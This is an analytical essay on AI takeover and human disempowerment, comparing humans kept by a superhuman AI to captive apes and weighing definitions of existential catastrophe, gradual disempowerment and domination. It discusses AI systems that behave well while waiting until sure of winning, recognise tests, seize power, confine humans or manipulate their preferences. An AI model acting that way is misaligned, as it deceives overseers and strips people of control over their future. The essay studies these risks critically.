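Researchers could test some of the contested premises on existing AI models. They could give a model a task in which avoiding harm to a person uses up some of its budget, then make the budget ten or a thousand times larger to see whether the model gives up a constant share or, as with the preference for peaches, a constant amount. They could also ask it to choose between helping the people already in a situation and replacing them with others who would be happier. If the model often chose replacement, that would support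 Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

Good results would be weaker evidence than bad ones. A model may recognise that it is being tested, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humane behaviour in training reveals fairly little about what an AI would do once it was smarter and had far more options. In *AI 2027*, people trust Consensus-1 a little more with every week that passes without treachery, but its good behaviour is no evidence of good intentions, because it is waiting until it is sure to win. Repeating the tests on successive models would be more informative. If concern for people faded as models became more capable or had longer to reflect on their goals, that would count heavily against Greenblatt's view. If it held steady, his view would gain some support, though the trend might not continue in an AI that no longer needed humans.

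The history of coups may help a little in judging whether an AI would need to kill people to take power. The premise about trade is the hardest to test, because it depends partly on aliens that nobody has detected.

Greenblatt doubts that the likelihood of human extinction after an AI takeover should change what most people do now. He writes that humans would lose their power whether that likelihood is 10% or 90%. The writer Vladimir Nesov calls a lasting loss of power "permanent disempowerment".

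## Which findings about apes carry over to humans

If an AI kept humans alive and in its power, they might suffer only some of the harms that captive apes do, depending on what causes each harm. Zoo orangutans are often overweight because of what their keepers feed them, and a keeper who knew more could change the diet. But however much a keeper knows, giving a monkey control over a noise requires giving it a working switch.

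### Four causes of harm

The harms of captivity have four main causes.

| Cause | Example among apes | Would a more capable keeper remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The keeper's ignorance | Zoos fed orangutans cultivated fruit and starchy pellets for decades | Mostly |
| The keeper's limited money or interest | The New York Blood Center stopped paying to feed chimpanzees on islands in Liberia | Lack of money, yes; lack of interest, no |
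| Lack of control itself | An ape can be healthy and still unable to leave its group or its enclosure | Only by giving some decisions back |
| Loss of a way of life passed between generations | Orphaned chimpanzees did worse with tools than those raised by their mothers | Partly |

Many harms have more than one cause. For example, keepers who raised infant apes often didn't know how much damage hand-rearing could do, and the infants also lost the mothers they would have learned from.

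Ignorance of what humans need should be the least serious problem under superhuman AI. Vets still don't know why captive chimpanzees' hearts scar, but an AI far more capable than human scientists could probably answer similar questions about humans quickly. It could also ask people what they want, though some ignorance would remain because people often can't say what they will want in ten years. An AI that understood people well enough to satisfy them might also know how to change what satisfies them.

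A capable AI would not be short of resources either. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans would take a tiny share of what it had, so if people lived in cramped shelters, the reason would be indifference. Greater intelligence doesn't remove indifference. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) point out that humans treat pets almost as persons and livestock as tools. They propose a "Shepherd Test" of how an AI treats weaker agents, and expect an AI that passes to see the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it. But an AI could pass and still domesticate humans, because their formula requires high scores for controlling weaker agents and using them for the AI's own goals, a moderate score for care, and none for moral reflection.

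A keeper can't cure a lack of control by making better decisions for those in its care, because they still aren't the ones deciding. The keeper could give some decisions back to them, or it could treat the effects of lacking control. Researchers have blocked learned helplessness in rats by acting directly on the brain, and an AI might find a similar treatment for humans. People might then feel well without controlling anything. Whether they would still be missing something depends partly on what control does for people, which researchers have studied directly.

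### Control in nursing homes and offices

Langer and Rodin's *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) tested whether nursing-home residents decline partly because they have almost nothing to decide. At a meeting on the fourth floor of a Connecticut home, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, and they received choices to make and a houseplant to look after. At a meeting on the second floor, she stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, and nurses watered the plants. The fourth-floor group had 47 residents and the second-floor group had 44, according to Save My Exams' *AP Psychology Article Analysis Question 2026* (2026).

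The residents with more responsibility became more alert and active than the others, and their general well-being improved. However, *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* in the World Database of Happiness lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%, so some of the results may describe only about half the residents.

Rodin and Langer followed up 18 months later and published the results in 1977. Seven of the 47 residents given more responsibility had died (15%), compared with 13 of the other 44 (30%). They reported a *z*-score of 3.14 for this difference, which means that a difference this large would occur in about one in 600 experiments if responsibility had no effect.

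That figure was wrong. The following year they corrected the score to 1.73 and called the result "only marginally significant", in a passage Hall quotes in *Hotels and houseplants*. Chance would produce a difference this large about once in 12 experiments. With groups this small, the results are consistent with anything from a slight increase in mortality to a fall of about 30 percentage points, so Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality.

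Even the corrected score makes the evidence look better than it is, because it treats the residents as if Langer and Rodin had assigned each one separately, when they assigned whole floors. They chose two floors with similar residents, but a kinder nurse on the fourth floor could have affected everyone there. Coyne, a psychologist quoted in the McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, suggests that changes in health-related behaviour could also explain such benefits. For example, someone who waters a plant has to get up and move about.

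Coyne found 848 citations of the study but only six of the correction. In an email discussion where Tollefsrud (2014) posted a link to the correction, the psychologist Stuart McKelvie wrote that he had reread both papers and found no serious errors. He noted that the raters did not know which group each resident belonged to, which is a strength, but said the result needed replication. Later experiments of this kind have been small. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared two groups of 14, and the World Database of Happiness's *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes a study of 40 residents in three groups, one of which took charge of a bird feeder.

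An experiment that Richard Schulz published in 1976 gives a reason to be careful with such interventions. Students visited residents of a retirement home for about two months. Ten residents chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted, ten got the same visits with advance notice, ten got them without notice, and ten had no visitors. Residents who controlled or could predict the visits did better than the rest, but those with control did no better than those with notice. Some of the benefit attributed to control may therefore come from predictability, as with the monkeys that could stop a noise.

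Schulz and Hanusa (1978) followed the residents for up to 42 months after the visits ended. The residents who had benefited from the visits lost those gains and declined sharply, while the others stayed fairly stable. Groups of ten are too small to show how common such a decline would be, but the result is consistent with the aggression of the monkeys that lost control over noise. Langer and Rodin's residents kept some of their gains, possibly because they could go on making their own decisions, whereas Schulz's residents lost their visitors.

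The Whitehall II study followed a much larger group, 10,308 British civil servants aged 35 to 55 when it began in the 1980s. Bosma and colleagues (1997) compared those who twice reported little control over their work with those who twice reported a great deal. The odds of new heart disease over about five years were 1.93 times as high in the low-control group. Personnel managers' ratings of the control each job allowed also predicted heart disease, so the result does not depend entirely on unhappy people describing their jobs as worse than they are.

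Nobody assigned the civil servants to their jobs at random, however, and people with little control at work often have less money and had harder childhoods. Bosma and colleagues adjusted for job grade and the usual risk factors, but such adjustments are never complete. Kivimäki and colleagues (2012) combined data on nearly 200,000 workers in 13 European studies and found that those with both demanding jobs and little control had a 23% higher risk of coronary heart disease. This result is not directly comparable with Bosma's because it also reflects job demands, but it suggests a modest effect.

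Changes to whole nursing homes provide some further support. The review *The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes homes that let residents direct more of their day and made their surroundings more homelike, after which adverse health events fell. The homes changed their layout and routines together, so greater control may not explain the whole improvement.

Together, these studies make it likely that having some control improves people's mood and activity, and plausible that it improves their health a little. They don't show that it greatly lengthens life. Their relevance to superhuman AI is limited, because an AI with excellent medicine could easily offset a 23% increase in the risk of heart disease. A sufficiently capable keeper could make up for the health effects of losing control, so the objection to such a keeper has to rest on something that medicine can't replace.

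### Skills that people no longer need

A superhuman AI could teach people much better than a human foster mother can teach an orphaned chimpanzee, so it need not leave people ignorant. But people learn difficult things largely because someone needs the result, and an AI that did everything better would remove much of that need.

Russell calls this danger enfeeblement. In *Human Compatible*, he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years passing knowledge on to the next generation. They had to, because civilisation would collapse if people stopped learning how to run it. If machines can run it, the practical reason for this effort disappears, and this transmission could end within a few generations. Russell thinks the remedy is mostly cultural. People would have to value being capable for its own sake, and machines that served them well would sometimes have to let them do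 things for themselves.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes how people could lose their autonomy even if an AI acted entirely in humanity's interests. They would first hand over decisions that bore or tire them, then more serious ones as the AI's results improved. Eventually, anyone who decided for themselves would do worse than someone who followed the AI's advice. Institutions would also prefer the AI's decisions, and people would lose the skills they needed to take those decisions back.

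Driving shows why each step can be reasonable. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. He imagines a car that refuses to take someone to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night because the roads are dangerous. Most people would accept the safer car but not the refusal, although both follow from letting the car minimise injuries. A passenger could avoid the refusal by keeping the final decision about whether to travel and leaving only the driving to the car. People can therefore delegate a task without giving up the choice of goals, though delegating may lead them to give up that choice too.

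The evidence that AI already erodes skills is weaker. Krook relies partly on a survey of 319 people who use generative AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. He infers that their other skills are wasting away as they turn to checking the AI's output. But the survey measured self-reported effort, not how well people could work without AI. Testing people later without the tools would be much more informative.

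Losing skills and losing the chance to act can also happen separately. In *The rise of the robots and the crisis of moral patiency* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes moral agents, who act and take responsibility, from moral patients, who can only benefit or suffer from what others do. He fears that relying on machines will leave people less able and less willing to act as agents. A surgeon could keep her skills by practising on models, but if her hospital lets only machines operate, she becomes more of a moral patient, at least at work.

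A capable keeper could only partly remove this harm. It could teach every skill and preserve every book, but the skills would matter only if it left important work undone until people did it, and some of that work would then go badly. An AI that let patients die so that surgeons could feel useful would be hard to defend. It would be much easier to defend one that left people to write their own laws and bring up their own children.

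### What humans can do that apes cannot

Humans would be in a somewhat different position from captive apes. Humans understand their situation, bargain, protest, keep records and govern together, and they would have built the AI that kept them. Some of these abilities would make captivity harder to bear, but several could help people avoid it.

A chimpanzee whose door is open probably doesn't know that her keepers could shut it. Humans under a superhuman AI would know that it could restrict them, and might find their dependence humiliating even if it never did. But as Schmidt notes, knowing the purpose of a restriction can also make it easier to bear.

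Humans also have more to lose than apes do. People under a superhuman AI could keep their homes and jobs and still lose the power to decide together how their society should change.

Records would make the loss of autonomy more obvious to humans than it is to apes. A gorilla born in a zoo cannot learn how gorillas live in a forest, but people born under an AI's control could read about elections and strikes. This might make them less content, but it would also help them rebuild what they had lost, provided the AI did not alter the records.

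Bargaining and protest work only if the other side needs something or cares about the complaint. Unlike zoo animals, humans under an AI might have no powerful outsiders on their side. Krook compares their position to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the life of someone it considers unable to manage it. The father of the singer Britney Spears controlled her money, work and daily schedule under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021, although she was still touring and giving complicated performances. In June 2021, she told a judge that she wanted her life back.

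Krook argues that the case shows how disempowering it is to have someone else make every decision, even for one's own good. The case is good evidence that a person can hate this, but weaker evidence about life under a perfect guardian, since many people doubted that the arrangement served her interests. She also had fans who could campaign for her and a court above her guardian, whereas an AI with the final say would have no judge above it.

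The most important difference from apes is that humans would have built their keeper. People can decide what AI systems to build, what to connect them to and whether to stop. This is an advantage only if people can act together, because a company or country that holds back may worry that another will not. If people failed to use this chance, they would also regret having brought about their situation, which gorillas cannot do.

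These advantages depend heavily on timing. Until an AI has the final say, people still control the data centres, electricity and laws it depends on, so they can bargain and enforce their decisions. Afterwards, they might still understand and resent their position but have little power to change it. The comparison with apes therefore becomes more accurate once people can no longer avoid being kept.

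### Contentment as evidence

If people living under an AI said they were happy, this would be better evidence than anything an ape can provide, because people can describe their lives and compare them with other lives. A keeper who ignored what they said would be arrogant. But the evidence would still be limited, because people adjust what they want to what they can get.

The philosopher Jon Elster calls the results of this process adaptive preferences. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and comes to believe they are sour. The fox's preference changes because the grapes are out of reach, without the fox learning anything about them or deciding to change. Elster contrasts this with deliberately learning to want less, which is compatible with autonomy, as when someone gives up an ambition after thinking about it.

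People can adapt even to serious deprivation. The economist Amartya Sen often cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers rated their health as poor or indifferent, but very few of the widows did, although there was little reason to think they were healthier. The widows may have come to expect less, or thought complaining was pointless.

Krook uses the more extreme case of slavery in the American South. Its defenders claimed that slaves were happy and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were unhappiest. Krook concludes that people deprived of freedom cannot be truly happy.

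Douglass's reply shows that slave owners misinterpreted what they heard, often because it suited them. It doesn't show that nobody could be happy under another's control, and slavery was so violent that it can't settle whether people could be happy under a gentle keeper. A stronger objection to such a keeper is that people can be happy and still have lost something important. Krook starts by assuming that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, so people who would trade some autonomy for a cure for cancer can reject his conclusion without disputing his account of how the loss would happen.

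Adaptation also doesn't make a preference worthless. People who lose the use of their legs may come to love sports they had never tried, and nobody should dismiss this because the accident limited their options. Everyone's tastes develop within limits. Contentment under an AI is especially poor evidence because the AI might have caused both the limits and the contentment. Bouneffouf and colleagues count manipulating people's preferences as part of domestication, and an AI that could do this could get people to report being content without improving their lives.

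A fair test would resemble opening a zoo door for several months. A town might run itself for ten years, with full information about life elsewhere, and then vote on whether to ask the AI back. The result could be hard to interpret if the town lost access to the AI's medicine during that time, because people might ask the AI back to save their children. The vote would show what people thought about being governed by the AI only if the AI supplied the same medicine whether or not it governed the town.

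### Control that people only believe they have

An AI might make people feel in control when they aren't, as in Tegmark's protector god scenario. Some evidence suggests that the feeling alone provides much of the benefit of control. In experiments by David Glass and Jerome Singer around 1970, people heard bursts of loud noise while they worked. Some had a button that would stop it, but the experimenters asked them not to press it unless they had to, and hardly anyone did. Afterwards, the people with a button persisted longer with insoluble puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes than those without one. Since they so rarely pressed it, a button connected to nothing would presumably have helped them just as much.

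Zukier (2017), in *Flipping Patients and Frames*, similarly defines personal control in medicine as a patient's sense that they can influence what happens, and argues that even a limited sense of control motivates people to persevere. If how life feels is all that matters, a keeper could provide buttons that seem to work but do nothing, and nobody would lose anything.

Robert Nozick argues against the view that only feelings matter in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines an experience machine that can give someone any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes in their brain. They wouldn't know it wasn't real. Nozick thinks most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they were.

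People may refuse to enter Nozick's machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their life outside it, almost half preferred to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't refute it, since more than half were willing to give up everything they knew for a life they knew only to be real. People born under an AI would face De Brigard's version of the choice, so they might well choose to stay even if people today would refuse to enter.

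The protector god also takes less away than Nozick's machine does, because people under its care have real friends and write real novels. But their successes may be the AI's doing rather than their own. This matters if people want to succeed and not only to feel successful. Most people seem to want this, since someone who learned that her career had been arranged would usually feel she had lost something, even if she had enjoyed every day of it.

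Real control also has a practical advantage over perceived control, whatever one thinks of the experience machine. Glass and Singer's volunteers felt better with a button they never pressed, but only a working button would have stopped the noise if it had become unbearable. Perceived control could be just as good only if the keeper never made a mistake or changed its goals. If it did either, people whose buttons did nothing would have no way to protect themselves.

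## What counts as survival, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

An AI could leave people healthy and contented but mistaken about how much they control. Humanity would have survived in the sense that people would still be alive. It would also be disempowered, because people could no longer shape their own future. Whether this would also be an existential catastrophe depends on the definition, and philosophers have proposed several since 2002.

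### Definitions of existential catastrophe

The idea of existential risk comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they would affect and how badly. He calls an outcome terminal if it kills its victims or irreversibly and greatly reduces their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. His examples are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence for one person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a whole people. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with a terminal outcome, one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

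By this standard, a permanent human zoo would be an existential catastrophe. A tyranny like Nazi Germany that ruled the world for ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could recover. Defining the standard by people's aspirations causes a problem, since people born in the zoo might aspire to nothing else. Bostrom's formal definition avoids this by referring to potential instead, but he doesn't say exactly what potential is.

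*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes in more detail how humanity could survive and still lose its future. In what Bostrom calls a flawed realisation, humanity develops nearly the most powerful technology possible but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can later put this right. A human population confined to Earth while an AI wasted the rest of the universe would fit this description.

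Bostrom, however, uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include machines. If conscious machines went on to live long and happy lives across the galaxy, humans could lose all their power without an existential catastrophe in his sense. He worries more about a future run by machines that are not conscious, because nobody would be there to enjoy its wealth. By the same reasoning, the gorillas' loss of power to humans was not a catastrophe if humans do enough good with their position, although it might still be one from the gorillas' point of view.

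Bostrom's definition also gives no clear answer when a loss is probably permanent but might not be. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, but it seems wrong to say that the takeover was no catastrophe. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, losing the last chance of escape would be a second catastrophe, while escaping would be an "existential eucatastrophe", a very large gain in expected value.

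In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord returned to the language of potential and defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three things this could mean:

- Potential could be the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects that a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave the best future possible, and so would not count as a catastrophe.
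- Potential could be expected value. Greaves prefers this meaning, which makes a definition based on potential equivalent to one based on expected value.
- Potential could be expected value on the assumption that humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves objects that many catastrophes worry people precisely because they don't expect humanity to act that well.

She uses extinction as the measure of how large a loss has to be. An event is an existential catastrophe if

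*EV before* − *EV after* > *α* × (*EV before* − *EV if extinct*)

where *EV* is expected value and *α* is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that *α* could be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. If *α* is 50%, a living but powerless humanity has suffered an existential catastrophe when it has lost more than half of what immediate extinction would have cost.

### Four ways of keeping humans

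The places where people keep apes suggest four cases for humans. In a human zoo, an AI keeps a breeding population and decides who lives with whom. In a sanctuary, it cares for everyone who was alive when it took power and lets them spend their days as they like, but allows no births. In a reserve, people grow their own food, raise families and run their towns, but the AI stops them from leaving Earth or building a rival. The fourth case is a reserve with a path to independence, where the AI gives up control in stages and people can check that it is doing so. Some released apes have made a similar transition, at least in their daily lives.

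| Decision | Zoo | Sanctuary | Reserve | Reserve with a path to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | AI | People, from what the AI supplies | People | People |
| Movement | AI | People, within the grounds | People, on Earth | People, on Earth at first |
| Company | AI | People | People | People |
| Breeding | AI | AI | People | People |
| Medical treatment | AI | People can refuse | People | People |
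| Leaving | AI | AI | AI | AI at first, then people |

The sanctuary might offer the most comfortable life of the four. An ape sanctuary can choose not to breed its animals because others of their kind live in the forest. If a sanctuary held every human and followed the same policy, humanity would go extinct when the last resident died, however gently they were treated, unless the AI could keep people alive indefinitely.

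How the cases are classified also depends on what happens outside them. The next table assumes that the AI does nothing valuable with the resources in the rest of the universe, and that most of the value of humanity's future depends on having them. It also assumes that people can never escape the zoo, the sanctuary or the reserve, but have a 90% chance of becoming independent in the fourth case.

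| Would it be an existential catastrophe? | Zoo | Sanctuary | Reserve | Reserve with a path to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of the human species only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bostrom (2002) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if people do become independent |
| Bostrom (2013) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if people do become independent |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, since the loss is only about 10% |
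| Ord (2020), if potential means the best possible future | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Greaves | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, since the loss is only about 10% |

The zoo and the reserve fall in the same class in every row, even though people on the reserve make five of the six decisions themselves. All the definitions except extinction concern how much value is lost across the whole future, and daily life on Earth has almost no effect on that amount if most of the value lies elsewhere. Someone choosing between the zoo and the reserve would care a great deal which one they got, so the label "catastrophe" is a poor guide to how bad each would be for the people in it.

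### How permanence and potential change the answer

The definitions agree about the ordinary reserve only because its people have no chance of escape. Suppose they had a 1% chance of independence. If potential means the best possible future, there has been no catastrophe, because that future is still possible. If potential means expected value, as Greaves prefers, there has been a catastrophe, because 99% of that value has gone. Under Bostrom's definitions, it is unclear whether there has been a catastrophe until the people either escape or die out.

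When the odds of independence are better, whether the reserve counts as a catastrophe depends on the threshold *α*. If independence would restore everything and the reserve is otherwise worth almost nothing, a chance *p* of independence means a loss of 1 − *p*. The reserve is then a catastrophe when *p* is below 50% if *α* is 50%, but only when *p* is below 10% if *α* is 90%. Both thresholds are reasonable, yet a reserve with a 30% chance of independence is a catastrophe under the first and not the second.

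The answer also depends on how good humanity's prospects were before the AI took power. Suppose people already had only an even chance of an independent future. A reserve that leaves them a 30% chance of one preserves three-fifths of what they could expect, and the 40% loss is not a catastrophe at either threshold. This is odd, because the same loss of power counts for less when people were already pessimistic. Greaves discusses an extreme version of the problem, in which everyone has known for years that a dictatorship is permanent. Judged by today's expectations, its takeover caused no loss. She suggests judging a takeover by what people could expect before it happened.

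People may not know whether their situation is permanent. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship uses powerful AI to make itself impossible to remove, but only its leaders know this, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. She says the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that discovering the truth later would only reveal it. People on a reserve could likewise believe in a path to independence that the AI never intended to let them take. The fourth case therefore requires that people can check the AI's progress in giving up control, because a promise alone wouldn't show whether the AI meant to keep it.

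Changing the assumption about the rest of the universe can matter as much as changing the odds. If the AI filled other galaxies with conscious beings whose lives went very well, even the human zoo might not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's or Greaves's definition. A person in the zoo could agree and still think something terrible had happened to humans.

### Losing power without a takeover

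Humanity could also lose its power without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. This is partly because people influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It is also because the systems depend on human work and thought, which creates an incentive to serve people even without deliberate control. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output.

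If AI does most work better and more cheaply, this dependence on people weakens. Companies that insist on human managers lose business to companies that don't. People who no longer earn wages have less influence as customers, and they can't put pressure on anyone by striking. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little reason to make sure its citizens have a say.

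People would probably notice that they were being replaced and try to use the state to protect their place in the economy. But companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and the resulting laws would make them richer still. The economy, the state and public opinion would each become harder to use as a defence against the others. Eventually, people could no longer command significant resources or influence what happens, even though no AI had betrayed its owner. Similarly, farmers could hem in the Virunga gorillas without intending to confine them.

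Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer through investments or a state income while their share of economic power shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms by the usual measures.

Kulveit and colleagues call the process existential because it would be global and effectively irreversible, and because people who cannot get enough resources may die out. This reasoning is strongest for absolute disempowerment. They also argue that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of potential even if nobody's living standards fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Someone who measures a future by how well people live could accept their whole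 account of the process and still reject that conclusion.

It is also unclear how complete the loss of power would be. If people could give their AIs instructions and rely on them, those who owned the most capable AIs might keep much of their power while everyone else lost theirs. That is a different danger from the disempowerment of the whole species, because some humans would still be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee AI work closely enough for this, because there would be too much of it and it would be too fast and complex.

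### Comfortable permanent disempowerment

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov thinks that humans will probably survive in comfort but without power if companies continue on their present course and soon build AIs that can develop technology without human help. Like Greenblatt, he thinks slight goodwill could be enough because providing for humans would take so few resources, and training on human writing might give AIs that much goodwill. He suggests that people probably wouldn't let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk.

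He also sees little reason for such AIs to treat humans badly. Farm animals suffer because people extract something valuable from them, and the same was true of laboratory chimpanzees. A superintelligence would have no comparable use for humans. If it kept them at all, it could easily give them as good a life as their resources allowed.

Nesov still regards this as a grave loss, because humans would never get more than a tiny share of the universe. Lack of resources is the one harm he doesn't expect an AI to fix, since matter is scarce even for a superintelligence. A small share would limit how long people could live and prevent them from ever becoming as capable as the AIs in charge. He would rather humanity waited, even for a thousand years, because most of the universe would still be within reach.

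Nesov wants to preserve the future of humanity, which need not include anyone now alive. In the comments, he accepts that an especially stingy AI could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. This would resemble a zoo letting its last chimpanzee die and then breeding new ones from frozen cells, which would bring back the species but none of the original animals.

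Others doubt that a comfortable arrangement would last. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks it unlikely that humans would survive for long once AIs controlled the future and most of its resources. A commenter on Nesov's post calls the balance fragile, because AIs would let humans die if they valued them slightly less and would share power with them if they valued them slightly more. Nesov thinks the goodwill could last indefinitely if the AIs were competent enough to keep their values from drifting. That is possible, but humans would depend completely on the goodwill lasting.

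Matthew Barnett, in a reply to Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argues that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He points out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and that people generally don't think this was bad.

David Duvenaud, who wrote the paper with Kulveit, used the English aristocracy as a warning in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, he said, yet they mostly missed out on a huge new source of wealth. Barnett and Duvenaud can both be right, since Duvenaud explains how a group loses power without a fight and Barnett judges the result. But the aristocrats lost their power to other people, and their grandchildren could still vote and find work. Humans might have no such place in an economy run by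 AIs. Barnett's comparison is more convincing if the AIs have lives that matter, because then someone other than the former rulers benefits.

A person could also welcome this future for the sake of people alive today, who might be cured of their diseases and live much longer. Nesov thinks most of the defensible arguments for hurrying rest on favoring people alive today, and he objects to putting them so far ahead of all later generations.

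### A billionth of the reachable universe

Nesov cites an estimate that about four billion galaxies are within reach. If humanity kept a billionth of the resources it could otherwise have had, it would have about four galaxies. Assuming a hundred billion stars per galaxy and eight billion people sharing them equally, each person would get 50 stars, compared with 50 billion if humanity had the whole reachable universe.

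How much humanity has lost depends on how value rises with resources. In the table, 100% means that humanity possesses the whole reachable universe, and the threshold for a catastrophe is 50%.

| How value depends on resources | Value kept | Value lost | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the resources are twice as good | 0.0000001% | 99.9999999% | Yes |
| Each tenfold increase adds the same amount, starting from one star | 56% | 44% | No |
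| Value depends on how well people now alive live, and 50 stars each is plenty | Nearly all | Almost none | No |

The 56% comes from dividing one number of tenfold increases by another. Going from one star to four galaxies takes 11.6 of them, and going from one star to four billion galaxies takes 20.6. The result depends heavily on the starting point. If value begins at one galaxy instead of one star, humanity keeps only about 6%, and the loss is again a catastrophe.

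Someone who thinks value rises in proportion to resources should therefore regard Nesov's comfortable future as almost as bad as extinction, while someone who cares mainly about the lives of existing people could regard it as the best thing that ever happened. The two might agree about every fact, including how the AI would behave.

But the loss could be large even if we care only about existing people. Bostrom points out in his 2013 paper that minds running on computers could live as long as their resources lasted. A person with 50 stars might then live only a billionth as long as the same person with 50 billion. Whether that is a terrible loss depends on whether the trillionth year of a life can be worth as much as the fiftieth.

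Counting resources also leaves out who controls them. One humanity might live in four galaxies where an AI makes all six decisions, while another has only the Solar System but governs itself. If value were proportional to the number of stars, the first would be 400 billion times better off, but few people would choose it on that basis.

### Survey questions that join extinction with disempowerment

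Surveys about AI risk often combine extinction and disempowerment. Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts since 2016, according to the group's *FAQ*. One question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

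In September 2026, AI Impacts published the results of its fourth survey, which researchers had answered in December 2024. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal that AI Impacts sampled.

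Portfolio warns that the figures are not estimates of extinction alone. The question combines extinction and disempowerment, so the doubling of the median could mean that researchers now think extinction is more likely, or that they think humans are more likely to lose power but survive. It could also mean that a different mix of people replied.

The word "similarly" makes the answers even harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 60% chance that humans live comfortably under AIs forever. She should answer 70% if she considers the comfortable outcome about as severe as extinction, and 10% if she doesn't. Two researchers who expect the same future could therefore give very different answers. Two others might both answer 10% even though one is thinking almost entirely of extinction and the other of a human reserve.

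The same ambiguity appears outside surveys. Dung's *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as an example of disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists experts' estimates of the probability of "doom", which run from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that people use the word to mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. LeCun and Yampolskiy clearly disagree about much more than the definition, but closer estimates may differ only because the experts define "doom" differently.

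Survey designers could ask separately about the likelihood of extinction, of a permanent loss of power in which most people live badly, and of one in which most people live well. They could then ask how bad each loss of power would be compared with extinction. The answers would show how much of researchers' disagreement is about what AI will do and how much is about what humans would have lost.

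## Whether rule by a benevolent AI would still be domination

People living comfortably under an AI would have lost their power. Whether they would also have lost their freedom is less obvious if the AI let them do as they liked. The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory implies that they would have, since under it a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that interference never happens.

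### Pettit's theory of freedom

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the idea of domination to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on the will of a master, the *dominus*. A generous master might let a slave do almost anything, but the slave still acted by permission. A modern example is an employer who can fire workers for their political opinions. Even if she lets them speak freely at election time, they can do so only because she is willing.

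Pettit's 1997 definition, which Sparrow quotes, has three conditions. One agent dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily,
3. the interference would affect choices that are otherwise open to the other.

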